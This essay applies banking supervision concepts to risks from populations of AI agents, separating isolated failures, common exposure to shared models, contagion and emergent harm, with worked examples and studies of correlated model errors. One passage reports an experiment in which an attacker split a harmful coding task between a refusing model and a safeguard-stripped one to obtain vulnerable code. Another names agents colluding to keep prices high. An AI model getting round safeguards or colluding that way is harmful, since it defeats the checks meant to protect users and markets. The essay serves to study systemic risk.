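# Microprudential and macroprudential supervision applied to harms from populations of AI agents

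## What is the difference between microprudential and macroprudential supervision?

Microprudential supervision is the oversight of individual banks and other financial institutions to keep each of them sound. Macroprudential supervision is the oversight of the financial system as a whole to prevent losses large enough to damage the economy. Regulators distinguish the two because institutions that each look sound can still fail together. They may hold the same bad loans, owe each other money, or react to bad news in the same way.

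A similar worry now arises about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps with limited human review. Many different organisations run them, often on the same few underlying models. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, apply the banking distinction to such agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They argue that the individual firm is the wrong level at which to look for the most serious risk.

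A bank takes deposits and lends most of the money out. If enough borrowers default, the bank's assets no longer cover what it owes, and it is insolvent. Supervisors therefore make banks hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors have to. How much capital a bank needs depends on what counts as a sound bank. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) offers a simple definition, in which a sound bank can still fail but its probability of insolvency is below a target the supervisor has chosen.

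Crockett ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and is where the term "macroprudential" developed. Clement (2010) found its earliest recorded use in the minutes of a June 1979 supervisors' meeting, where officials were worried about the pace of bank lending to developing countries. A Bank of England paper that October explained why the term was needed: each bank's lending can grow at a rate that looks sustainable even when the growth of total lending does not. The term appeared only in unpublished documents until 1986, and nobody defined it carefully until Crockett's speech to banking supervisors in September 2000. According to *Tower of Contrarian Thinking* (Baker, 2020), important regulatory committees and some national supervisors, especially in the United States, resisted significant parts of the framework until the financial crisis of 2007–08. The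 G20 governments endorsed it in 2009, and it then shaped Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the crisis.

### Borio's comparison

The standard statement of the difference is a five-row table in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (Borio, 2003), an essay by a BIS economist.

| | Macroprudential | Microprudential |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate objective | Limit distress across the financial system | Limit distress at individual institutions |
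| Ultimate objective | Avoid lost economic output | Protect consumers (investors and depositors) |
| Model of risk | Partly endogenous: participants' own behaviour produces some of it | Exogenous: it arrives from outside |
| Correlations and common exposures | Important | Irrelevant |
| Setting of controls | Top-down, from system-wide distress | Bottom-up, from each institution's own risk |

Borio exaggerated the contrast between the two columns to help readers see how supervisors combine both approaches in practice. The approaches differ less in their tools than in their goals and their view of risk. A capital requirement, for example, can serve either purpose.

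The difference in the two rows on objectives is clearest for a depositor with insurance. If her bank fails, she gets her savings back, which meets the microprudential goal, but she may still lose her job in the recession that follows. Crockett cited International Monetary Fund estimates that the direct costs alone had exceeded 10 per cent of GDP in more than a dozen banking crises over the previous 15 years. In Borio's view, the macroprudential objective therefore in a sense includes the microprudential one, because it counts people's losses whether they bear them as depositors, as workers or in any other role.

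For the rows on correlation and calibration, both men compared the financial system to a portfolio of securities, with each institution as one security. The macroprudential supervisor worries about tail losses (rare, very large ones) on the portfolio as a whole. The microprudential supervisor worries equally about tail losses on each security and does not try to control the total.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and each failure counts as a loss of 1. The expected loss is one bank a year. If the failures are independent, five or more banks fail in the same year only about once in 290 years. The expected shortfall, a common measure of tail risk, is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of years, which here is about 4.4 banks. Now suppose instead that all 100 banks hold the same asset and fail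 exactly when it collapses, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Each bank's chance of failure and the expected loss are unchanged, but the expected shortfall rises to 100 banks. A supervisor who assessed only each bank's individual chance of failure would rate the banks the same in both cases.

A top-down supervisor first decides how large a tail loss the system may bear, then sets each institution's requirement according to how much it adds to that loss. A large bank therefore faces a stricter standard than a small bank with the same chance of failure, whereas a microprudential standard would treat them alike. Crockett pointed out that macroprudential supervision does not automatically mean more capital. The total could be higher or lower than under a uniform standard, depending on the sizes of the institutions and how far their exposures overlap.

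Borio listed several limits of the analogy. It treats a given loss as equally harmful to the economy whichever institution suffers it, and it blurs the differences between banks and other firms and between institutions and markets. He also warned that "correlation" is a loose term here. The concern is losses that coincide in extreme cases, which an ordinary correlation coefficient can miss. He acknowledged that how to split an institution's risk into shared and individual parts was an open research question.

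### Risk that the participants make themselves

The remaining row, on the model of risk, is the least intuitive. Portfolio theory usually assumes that an investor's choice of holdings doesn't affect the sources of risk. Borio argued that in a financial system the portfolio partly shapes those sources, which makes the risk endogenous.

The best-known illustration is the opening of London's Millennium Bridge in June 2000, which *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) describes. The deck swayed so violently that some pedestrians clung to the rails. Engineers later found that it responded to sideways vibrations of one cycle per second. A walking person pushes sideways at that rate, with a tiny force of about 25 newtons. When thousands of people walk at random, their pushes to the left and right should cancel out. But once something sets the deck moving, everyone adjusts their stance at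 the same moment, which pushes the deck further and makes them adjust again. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as the crowd rose to 156 people, then sharply when ten more joined.

Each pedestrian on the bridge was walking normally, and testing any one of them alone would not have predicted the wobble. Danielsson and Shin gave two conditions for endogenous risk: individuals react to their environment, and their actions affect it. They argued that financial risk is usually treated like roulette, where the bets do not affect the wheel, but is actually like poker. Their main financial example is traders who are forced to sell when prices fall, and whose sales push prices down further.

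Treating risk as exogenous is often a reasonable shortcut, since one small bank cannot move the economy. Danielsson and Shin saw little harm in it when markets are calm, but supervisors want risk models mainly for turbulent markets.

### Do sound parts make a sound whole?

The two perspectives disagree about how the soundness of a financial system depends on the soundness of its institutions. In Borio's account, a microprudentialist holds that the system is sound if and only if each institution in it is sound. Borio rejected this view, holding that a system can be unsound even if all its institutions are sound, and sound even if some are not.

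Financial stability does not require every institution to be sound. Some institutions, and even groups of institutions, can fail without much cost to the economy. Trying to save all of them may also do harm, because creditors who expect a rescue stop watching what banks do with their money, and the banks take more risk. This is what Crockett meant when he said the microprudential approach "may strive for too much".

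It is harder to argue that the soundness of each bank is not sufficient for the soundness of the banking system. Crockett granted that, at one level, it is a truism that the system has not failed if no bank has. He objected to the way supervisors pursue soundness. In a recession, it is prudent for any single bank to tighten its lending standards. When all banks do so, businesses that depended on credit get into trouble, the downturn deepens, and the banks' existing loans get worse, so each bank may end up weaker despite having acted sensibly.

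The disagreement is largely about what "sound" means. If a sound bank is one that will survive whatever the other banks do, then individual soundness comes close to guaranteeing a sound system, but nobody can verify it by looking at one bank. If a sound bank is one that meets a standard set for it alone, supervisors can check that, but banks that all meet the standard can still fail together. Joint failure can come from interaction, as when the pedestrians responded to each other through the bridge, or from shared exposure, as when the 100 banks that held the same asset failed together without ever dealing with each other.

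### How crises start, and how they build

Borio made a related distinction between two views of systemic risk, the risk that the system as a whole breaks down. On the commonly held view, a crisis begins when one institution fails, perhaps through mismanagement, and the failure spreads. Banks that lent to the failed bank take losses, and depositors elsewhere panic. This process is called contagion. On this view, the original shock comes from outside the system, which only amplifies it. The failures of Bankhaus Herstatt, a German bank that collapsed in 1974, and the British bank Barings had the potential to spread in this way.

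In the view Borio preferred, many institutions build up the same exposures over years of good times, when credit is easy and asset prices are rising. Each institution's loans look safe because the others are lending too. Eventually something reverses the process. He called the trigger the least interesting part of the story, because by then the system is so stretched that many different events could have caused the reversal. His examples were the banking crises in Latin America in the 1980s, in the Nordic countries and Japan around the end of that decade, and in East Asia later in the 1990s.

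He thought that crises of this kind had done far more damage than the domino kind. He based this mainly on a pattern he saw across historical episodes, with some support from a study of Austrian banks, and he acknowledged that economists understood these processes poorly. The two views also overlap somewhat, because banks that lend to one another acquire some common exposure. Still, which view fits a given case matters in practice, because barriers between institutions can stop one failure from causing others but don't help institutions that already share the same weakness.

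Common exposure also changes which institutions supervisors should watch. In a later lecture, *Implementing a macroprudential framework*, Borio (2010) argued that macroprudential policy involves more than watching a few giant banks. Small institutions that are individually unimportant can be "systemically important as a group" if their exposures are similar enough. He noted that the largest banks did not generate the turmoil in the US banking crisis of the Great Depression.

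Macroprudential supervisors usually analyze systemic risk along two dimensions. The cross-sectional dimension concerns how risk is spread across the system at one moment, including who is exposed to what and who would fail together. The time dimension concerns how total risk builds up and unwinds. The typical problem here is procyclicality, which means that participants tend to react to an upswing or downturn in ways that amplify it. According to a VoxEU column written during the crisis, rising asset prices, easier credit and a growing appetite for risk reinforce one another in an upswing, and the reverse process runs faster.

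Borio recommended addressing the cross-sectional dimension by tightening standards on each institution in line with its contribution to system-wide risk, and the time dimension by making institutions build up buffers in good years that they can run down in bad ones. The two dimensions also need different measures. Market prices are useful for estimating which institutions would fail together, but they can be misleading about how much risk is building up, because measured risk tends to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when the system is most fragile. A supervisor that relies on a single measure of systemic risk will therefore misread at least one of the two dimensions.

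### AI agents, and what "sound" could mean for one

An AI agent does more than a chatbot that only answers questions. To count as an agent in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 leading products (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a product had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the outside world through software tools, and cope with loosely specified tasks.

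Most agents run on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that can support many products. The developer makes the model, and the deployer puts an agent built on it to work, for example to handle a retailer's refunds. Legal terms vary. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". The paper separates the deployer, who adapts the model, from the firm that finally uses it. It also observes that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, while the firms that use them know the setting but may not know the limitations.

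An agent population is a large number of agents, usually under different organisations, that share models, tools or an environment. Such sharing is normal. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 almost all of the 30 products relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an outage or safety flaw in one model family could affect many products at once. In banking, this is called a common exposure.

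It is less obvious what corresponds to a sound bank. One candidate comes from Nagaraj and Lee, who adapt the formula that banks use for the expected loss on a loan. A bank multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults by the fraction of the money it would then lose and by the amount outstanding. For an agent, the formula becomes:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

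The blast radius is how much the agent can reach. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 1 task in 10,000 and each time ruins half the records it can reach. If it can reach 2,000 records, the expected harm is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 2,000, or 0.1 records per task. Limiting it to 200 records cuts that to 0.01 without improving the underlying model. An agent would count as sound if its expected harm were below some limit, much as a bank counts as sound if its probability of insolvency is low enough.

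But an average can hide rare disasters. The agent in the example does nothing wrong for thousands of tasks and then destroys 1,000 records at once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller profile, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The profile covers whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes and faults, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how bad its failures are. The paper keeps the score for bad failures out of the overall average so that good behaviour elsewhere cannot mask a catastrophe. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, it found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

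Both proposals assess one agent at a time, but at least one of the qualities they reward can be a risk when many firms use the same agent. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. This makes sense for a single deployer, because a predictable failure is easier to plan around than a random one. But if a thousand firms run copies of the same highly consistent agent and one copy fails a task, nearly all the others will probably fail it too.

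## When is a harm emergent rather than one agent's failure?

Suppose 1,000 AI agents reorder the same product for shops, all from one warehouse. The largest agent buys for a supermarket chain that needs 10,000 units a week, and the other 999 buy for shops that together need 80,000. The warehouse holds 120,000 units and fills orders as they arrive, so in a normal week it meets the full demand of 90,000. One week, the agents order 180,000 units, and orders for 60,000 go unfilled.

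At least four stories would explain that week:

1. The supermarket's agent adds a zero to its order and asks for 100,000 units. All the others order normally.
2. The supplier sells the product in packs of two. An update to the foundation model behind all 1,000 agents makes them read "pack" as "single unit", so each orders twice what its shop needs.
3. One agent misreads a delivery email and posts a notice, on a channel the agents share, that the product is about to run out. The others repeat the notice, and everyone orders two weeks' supply.
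4. A few shops bring forward next week's order because of a local festival, which adds 5,000 units. Every agent can see how much stock the warehouse has left. The most cautious ones notice it falling faster than usual and order a week early. That makes it fall faster still, so others follow, until every agent has ordered two weeks' supply.

No agent makes a mistake in the early-orders example. Ordering ahead starts as a cheap precaution. Once early orders pass 30,000 units, the warehouse can no longer serve everyone, and an agent that waits may leave its shop with empty shelves.

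The shortage is the same size in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Someone has to correct one agent, withdraw an update, check notices before agents act on them, or change how the warehouse takes orders.

### Telling the causes apart

One way to separate the stories is to change one feature of the situation and ask whether the shortage would still have happened. The resulting classification is a new synthesis, not an established standard. It builds on Borio's contrast between crises that spread from one failure and crises that arise from shared exposures, and on research into multi-agent AI and industrial accidents. The tests are thought experiments, and whether anyone can run them on a real event is a separate question.

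The first test is whether one agent would have caused the harm alone, with no other agents and with shop staff placing their usual orders by hand. The shops stay in the scenario because otherwise nobody could go short. The added zero would still empty the warehouse, since the supermarket's 100,000 units come on top of the other shops' usual 80,000. That makes it an isolated failure, however many shops it hurts. In the other three stories, no single agent could have caused the shortage. Even the supermarket's agent, ordering double, would have brought the total to only 100,000.

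If no agent could have caused the harm alone, the next test is whether it would still occur if the agents stopped interacting but kept the same foundation model. The misread units would still produce orders for 180,000, so that harm comes from common exposure. The false notice would reach nobody. The early orders would stop at the festival's 5,000, and the total of 95,000 would be well within the warehouse's capacity.

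This test has to cut every path between agents, not only messages. In the early-orders story, the agents never contact each other, but each reacts to a stock level that the others have changed. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, count such indirect influence through the environment as interaction, alongside direct communication. They also describe an experiment by Altmann and colleagues in which two agents with no way to communicate often blocked each other in a narrow passage between two rooms.

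Now suppose instead that the agents can still affect one another, but different developers have built their models separately, so the models have no flaw in common. Misreading the units becomes one agent's mistake. The false notice still spreads if a reasonable buyer would take it seriously whatever model it runs on. The agents also still order early, because that is a sensible response to falling stock. The same test applies to anything else the agents share, such as a data feed.

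Interaction among the agents causes the shortage in both stories, but only the panic starts with one agent's fault. If every agent had met the standard set for it individually, the one that misread the email would have read it correctly and there would have been no panic, so that shortage is contagion. In the early-orders story, every agent met its standard and the shortage happened anyway, which makes it emergent harm.

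Some harms are mixed cases, which require both interaction between agents and a shared model. Suppose the wording of the false notice fools only agents built on one particular model. If all 1,000 agents run on that model and the notice circulates, orders double and the warehouse runs short. If nobody passes the notice on, almost nothing happens. If the notice circulates but only a quarter of the orders come from agents on that model, orders total 112,500 units, which the warehouse can supply.

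The table shows whether the shortage remains after each change.

| Story | Only one agent exists | Interaction cut, model shared | Models independent, interaction kept | Every agent meets its own standard | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Isolated failure |
| Misread units | No | Yes | No | No | Common exposure |
| Copied notice | No | No | Yes | No | Contagion |
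| Early orders | No | No | Yes | Yes | Emergent harm |
| Notice that fools one model | No | No | No | No | Mixed case |

A shortage that no single agent could have caused might still occur when only the interaction is cut, and also when only the models are separated. The bad update and the false notice may have arrived in the same week, with either one enough to cause the shortage. Or the agents may have had little to do with it, for example if the factory burned down. Removing the interaction and the shared model together would show which explanation is correct.

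### Why a shared failure is not an emergent one

The misread units are not an emergent harm, even though the shortage appeared only when 1,000 orders came together. Each agent would have placed the same order if the other 999 had never existed. Nothing passed from one agent to another, and their orders simply added up at the warehouse.

It helps to split each agent's order into parts:

order = usual need + own error + shared error + reaction to other agents

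The agents ordered 90,000 units too many in every story. In the story of the added zero, one agent's error caused the whole excess. In the story of the misread units, an error the agents shared caused all of it. In the story of the early orders, the agents' reactions caused all but the festival's 5,000 units. In the story of the copied notice, a small part came from one agent's error and a large part from the other agents' reactions.

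*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between emergent behaviour and "mere accumulations". In mathematical terms, Nagaraj and Lee argue that once each agent's behaviour depends on the rest, the harm from a fleet is a fixed point, a level of activity that sustains itself, rather than a sum. The warehouse example has two fixed points. If everyone orders normally, nobody has a reason to order early, and orders stay near 90,000. If everyone orders double, everyone has a reason to keep doing so, and orders stay at 180,000 while the fear lasts. The misread units have no such dynamic. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a common shock, which hits the whole fleet at once from outside.

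System-wide harm therefore includes more than emergent harm. A supervisor responsible only for emergent harm could isolate all the agents from one another, and the warehouse could still be 60,000 units short.

The reverse mistake is also possible, because agents can fail together without sharing a flaw. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, their failures have a common factor even without a common shock. Someone who saw only that 1,000 agents had doubled their orders in the same week could not tell whether they had misread units or ordered early.

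### Borderline cases

Whether a harm counts as contagion or as emergent depends on how strict the standard for individual agents is. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how well it could answer ten factual questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite eliminated about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers.

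If eight different agents had each done one rewrite, whether the harm was emergent would depend on the standard applied to each agent. If an agent may lose up to one fact in ten, all eight pass and the final article is still unreliable, so the harm is emergent, but if no errors are allowed, all eight fail and the harm is contagion. The experiment also doesn't quite show that the damage needs several agents, because one model did all the rewriting. A single agent that kept revising its own article would probably have done much the same damage.

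Someone therefore has to set the standard for judging an agent's conduct before the harm occurs. Otherwise a critic can relabel any emergent harm as some agent's failure.

Making the models independent can also create a harm. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In 40 simulated scenes, versions without this training failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles twice, while the trained pair failed 31 times. Each model followed the rule it had learned, and neither rule is dangerous if everyone uses it. The harm came from the difference between the models. The researchers built in the clash deliberately, so the result shows that such failures are possible but is little evidence of how common they are. A standard requiring each car to know the local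 rule would also have caught one of the two models. Still, the result is a reason not to treat variety as a cure for every system-wide harm.

Mixed cases can also be emergent. Suppose all the restocking agents run on one model and start ordering early at the same stock level, within the same minute. Agents on different models might have ordered early at different levels over several days, giving the warehouse time to restock. Every agent still acts sensibly and the shortage still needs interaction, so it is emergent, but it also needs the shared model. Hammond and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. They say that trading programs with similar strategies that follow the same signals may all buy or sell at once, and they think the problem could get much worse if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly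 different agents.

### Sorting by the agents' goals

Hammond and colleagues begin much as the tests do, by excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. They then depart from the tests by sorting failures according to the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, while conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high.

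Under this scheme, the early orders are a case of conflict. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which someone could do better without anyone doing worse. The label depends on who the agents work for. If one company owned all 1,000 shops and had given every agent the same goal, these orders would count as miscoordination, even though the mechanism would not change.

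The counterfactual tests miss this difference. A single owner can tell its agents to stop, but rival shops need a rule or an incentive that makes it worthwhile to wait. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse because more capable agents are better at pursuing their own side's interests.

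The scheme fits the misread units less well, because the agents' goals don't matter there. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from incompetence or vulnerability instead of goals, and they cover these in a separate list of seven risk factors. They place shared foundation models under "network effects", next to errors that spread from agent to agent, and describe the shared model as a heavily connected point in a network. This is a fair description of the dependencies, but it groups two different problems together. As with banks, barriers between agents can contain a spreading error but not a flaw they all share.

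Hammond and colleagues' category of "emergent agency" is much narrower than emergent harm. It covers goals or capabilities that belong to a group of agents but to none of its members, as when a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. The restocking agents have no collective goal, but their early orders still empty the warehouse. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, or of one that posed an obvious risk. Because this concerns only one unusual kind of emergence, it isn't evidence that emergent harm is rare.

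Hammond and colleagues describe a harder case, an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which an attacker split a harmful programming task between a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and a weaker one with its safeguards removed. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time, but together they produced it 43 per cent of the time. Hammond and colleagues call this an accumulation rather than true emergence. The tests lead to a similar verdict for a different reason. The harm needed both models, but one of them would have failed any reasonable standard for a safe model. If both models had met their standards, the same result would count as emergent.

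### Large harms and emergent harms

Darius and colleagues, researchers at the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, distinguish systemic risk from emergent behaviour, which people often confuse. They define systemic risk by its size, as a risk that could seriously impair all or a large part of a system or seriously damage things that society values, and emergent behaviour by its source, the interaction of the system's parts. This report's classification also separates them.

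The study then covers only risks that are both. It lists 17, and several closely match the restocking stories. In "initial signal propagation", a system spreads and reinforces an early decision that may be wrong, as with the copied notice. In "strategic misalignment", agents adapt rationally to what the system is doing and so reinforce it, as with the early orders. The description of another risk, "strong coupling", marks the boundary with common exposure almost exactly. According to the study, its main driver is that agents rely on and trust each other, rather than that they "come to the same decision independently". The agents that misread the units did so independently, so the study doesn't cover that case, although it leaves just as many shelves empty.

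They also define emergence a little differently, calling a system's behaviour emergent if nobody can deduce or explain it from the behaviour of single components. Emergence then depends partly on what an observer can work out. The early orders are quite easy to explain with some arithmetic, but they are still emergent under the counterfactual tests, because the explanation still depends on interaction and doesn't reveal a faulty agent. The counterfactual tests seem safer for a supervisor, since a harm shouldn't change category when analysts get better at predicting it.

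The study by Darius and colleagues adds most on the structure of emergent harm. It borrows a typology from Fromm, who grouped emergent behaviour by the feedback between a system and its parts. In his scheme, the dangerous pattern has feedback that pushes in only one direction. The warehouse fits this pattern well, because falling stock leads to more orders, which make the stock fall further, and nothing counteracts the fall. The study also cites Rushby, who found two general ways for safe components to make an unsafe system. Either the components interact in a way that no designer expected, or something unexpected travels along a known path. The early orders are an example of the second, since the supplier had chosen to show its stock level to every buyer.

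The 17 risks come from a literature review and from scenarios the researchers constructed, mainly about electricity grids and welfare systems. They are good evidence that such harms could happen, but weak evidence of how often they will.

### Accidents in which nothing failed

Charles Perrow drew a similar distinction in his theory of normal accidents, which he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains that the theory contrasts component failure accidents with system accidents. A component failure accident is preventable and happens because something breaks or someone makes a serious mistake. In a system accident, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer or operator foresaw.

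The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any of them separately, but together they produced misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

In Perrow's theory, as in the tests, the size of a disaster does not reveal its type. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but the article attributes it to large, avoidable mistakes and doesn't count it as a system accident. Perrow's system accidents differ from emergent harms because they always begin with failures. The accident at Three Mile Island would not pass the last test for emergent harm, because it would not have happened if the four components had worked. Contagion is the closest fit, since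 repairing the faulty parts would have prevented the harm, although several separate faults combined rather than one fault spreading.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out that Perrow studied accidents that result from failures, but components that are working properly can also interact in unsafe ways. This is the closest match in safety engineering to emergent harm. They therefore argue that reliability and safety are different properties. An employee or an agent can do its job perfectly every time and still contribute to an accident if the job is wrong for the system. The early-ordering agents, for example, were very reliable at keeping their own shops stocked.

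Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. He concluded that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects others. They think he concluded this because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, and adding backup parts and safety devices makes a system more complicated. They accept that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also loosen the connections between parts. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

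How well this advice applies to agents depends on the cause of the harm. Hiding the warehouse's stock level from the agents would prevent the early orders, and a filter on the shared channel would stop the false notice, but neither would help with the misread units. Slack, which *Accidents, Normal* lists as another feature of loosely coupled systems, protects against more of these causes. A warehouse with 180,000 units would have got through that week in all four stories, but it would have had to store twice the normal demand.

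## Why do many agents fail at once?

A fault can disable many agents either because they all have it from the start (common exposure) or because it spreads from one agent to others (contagion).

Common exposure has the same effect on agents as on the 100 banks that held the same asset. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day, an average of 10 fail per day, whether they fail independently or together. Over the worst 5 per cent of days, the average is about 17 if they fail independently and 200 if they always fail together, because all 1,000 fail on one in five of those days and none fail on the rest.

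The gap between agents that fail independently and agents that fail together widens as the population grows. With 100,000 independent agents, the share failing on the worst 5 per cent of days drops from 1.7 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, because good and bad luck cancel out more completely. If the agents fail together, the share stays at 20 per cent however many there are.

### A floor that more agents cannot lower

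Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. They split the harm from each agent into a shared part and a part of its own:

harm from agent k = aₖ × J + ξₖ

J is a common shock, such as a bad update to the foundation model. It equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The number aₖ is the agent's exposure to the shock, which averages 1 across the population. The last term, ξₖ, covers the agent's own mishaps, which are independent of everyone else's and average μ. As the population grows, the expected shortfall of the harm per agent approaches a floor:

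floor = M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

Here 1 − τ is the share of cases counted as the worst, so τ is 0.95 for the worst 5 per cent. The formula applies when the shock's probability, p, is at most 1 − τ.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the model with invented numbers. The shock has size 1 and probability 0.03, and the agents' own mishaps average 0.15. The expected loss per agent is 0.03 + 0.15, or 0.18. The floor is 0.03 / 0.05 + 0.15, or 0.75, and a simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Nagaraj and Lee describe fitting the model to real deployments as the main open problem.

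The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. In a large population, the agents' own mishaps come to about 0.15 per agent on both good and bad days. Averaging over more agents doesn't shrink the shock, because it hits them all at once and each added agent on the same model has the same exposure. The shock is present in three-fifths of the worst cases, which adds 0.6.

The floor does fall if the shock becomes rarer or smaller, or if some agents are not exposed to it. Suppose half the agents in the illustration moved to a second model that has its own shocks, just as often but at unrelated times. The expected loss would still be 0.18, but the expected shortfall would drop from 0.75 to about 0.66. Spreading the agents evenly over ten such models would lower it to about 0.32. The benefit of using more models therefore depends on whether they fail at unrelated times.

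The theorem also assumes that the shock reaches every agent at the same moment, which a shared flaw does not guarantee. Suppose 1,000 law firms use a model that misreads 1 contract in 100, and each firm gives it one unrelated contract a day. About ten firms get a misreading each day, and the total is as steady as if they had all used different models. But if they all receive the same new standard contract one morning and the model misreads it, they all go wrong together. Common exposure is dangerous when something triggers the shared weakness in many agents at once, such as an update, an outage, a new document format or a false news story.

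### The regulator's dilemma

Banks can end up with the same exposures by following good advice to diversify. Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that when banks spread their investments, each bank is less likely to fail but a systemic crisis is more likely.

In a simple example, two banks each hold a different asset. The loss on each asset is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the two losses are independent, and a bank fails if it loses more than 0.8. Each bank therefore fails with probability 0.20, and both fail with probability 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04.

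Now the banks swap half their holdings, so that each owns half of both assets. A bank then fails only if the two losses average more than 0.8, or add up to more than 1.6. If the two losses are plotted as a point in a square with sides of 1, this happens when the point lands in a corner triangle whose short sides are 0.4 long. The triangle's area is 0.08, so each bank's chance of failure falls from 0.20 to 0.08. But the banks now have identical holdings and always fail together, so the chance of a joint failure doubles from 0.04 to 0.08.

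A microprudential supervisor would approve the swap, because each bank is safer. Whether the public should approve depends on how much worse a joint failure is. If every failure costs 1 and a joint failure adds an extra cost, the swap reduces the total expected cost as long as that extra cost is below 6. Above that, two riskier banks that fail separately are better. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "Regulator's Dilemma" for this conflict between what is safest for each bank and what is safest for the system.

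Deployers of AI agents can end up in the same position more directly, by all buying the best product. Suppose model A breaks down on 1 day in 100 and model B on 2 days in 100, independently, and each breakdown disables every agent built on that model. If 1,000 deployers all choose A, they suffer an average of 10 failures a day, and all 1,000 are down together on 1 day in 100. If half chose B instead, the average would rise to 15, but all 1,000 would be down together on only 1 day in 5,000.

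Which arrangement looks safer depends on how many of the worst days the supervisor averages over. Over the worst 1 per cent of days, splitting the deployers between A and B cuts the average number of failures from 1,000 to 510. Over the worst 5 per cent, it raises the average from 200 to 300, because that measure also counts the more frequent days when one model is down. A supervisor who wants to prevent total breakdown has to use a measure limited to few enough of the worst days to reflect that risk.

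No single deployer has a reason to choose B, since it would suffer the extra breakdowns itself while everyone shared the benefit. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call this a collective action problem and doubt that any deployer can solve it alone. The shift to uniformity may also be sudden. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investment firms whose managers feel career pressure to adopt AI when their peers do. They find that as this pressure gradually rises, the market can switch abruptly from a mix of methods to almost everyone relying on similar AI signals.

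### Do different models make different mistakes?

People worried about everyone using one algorithm before there were AI agents. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of "algorithmic monoculture" to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when they all adopt it, because they then make the same errors. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often systems with shared components reject the same people.

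Using models from different companies helps prevent simultaneous failures only if those models make different mistakes. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether this is true of language models, the text-based foundation models behind most agents.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early test of whether models make the same mistakes. It examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, focusing on cases where two models were both wrong. With three wrong options, two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The tested models did so 60 per cent of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guessing.

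Later studies found the same tendency in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that move together perfectly. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to the paper. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

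A standard formula turns such correlations into an effective number of independent opinions:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

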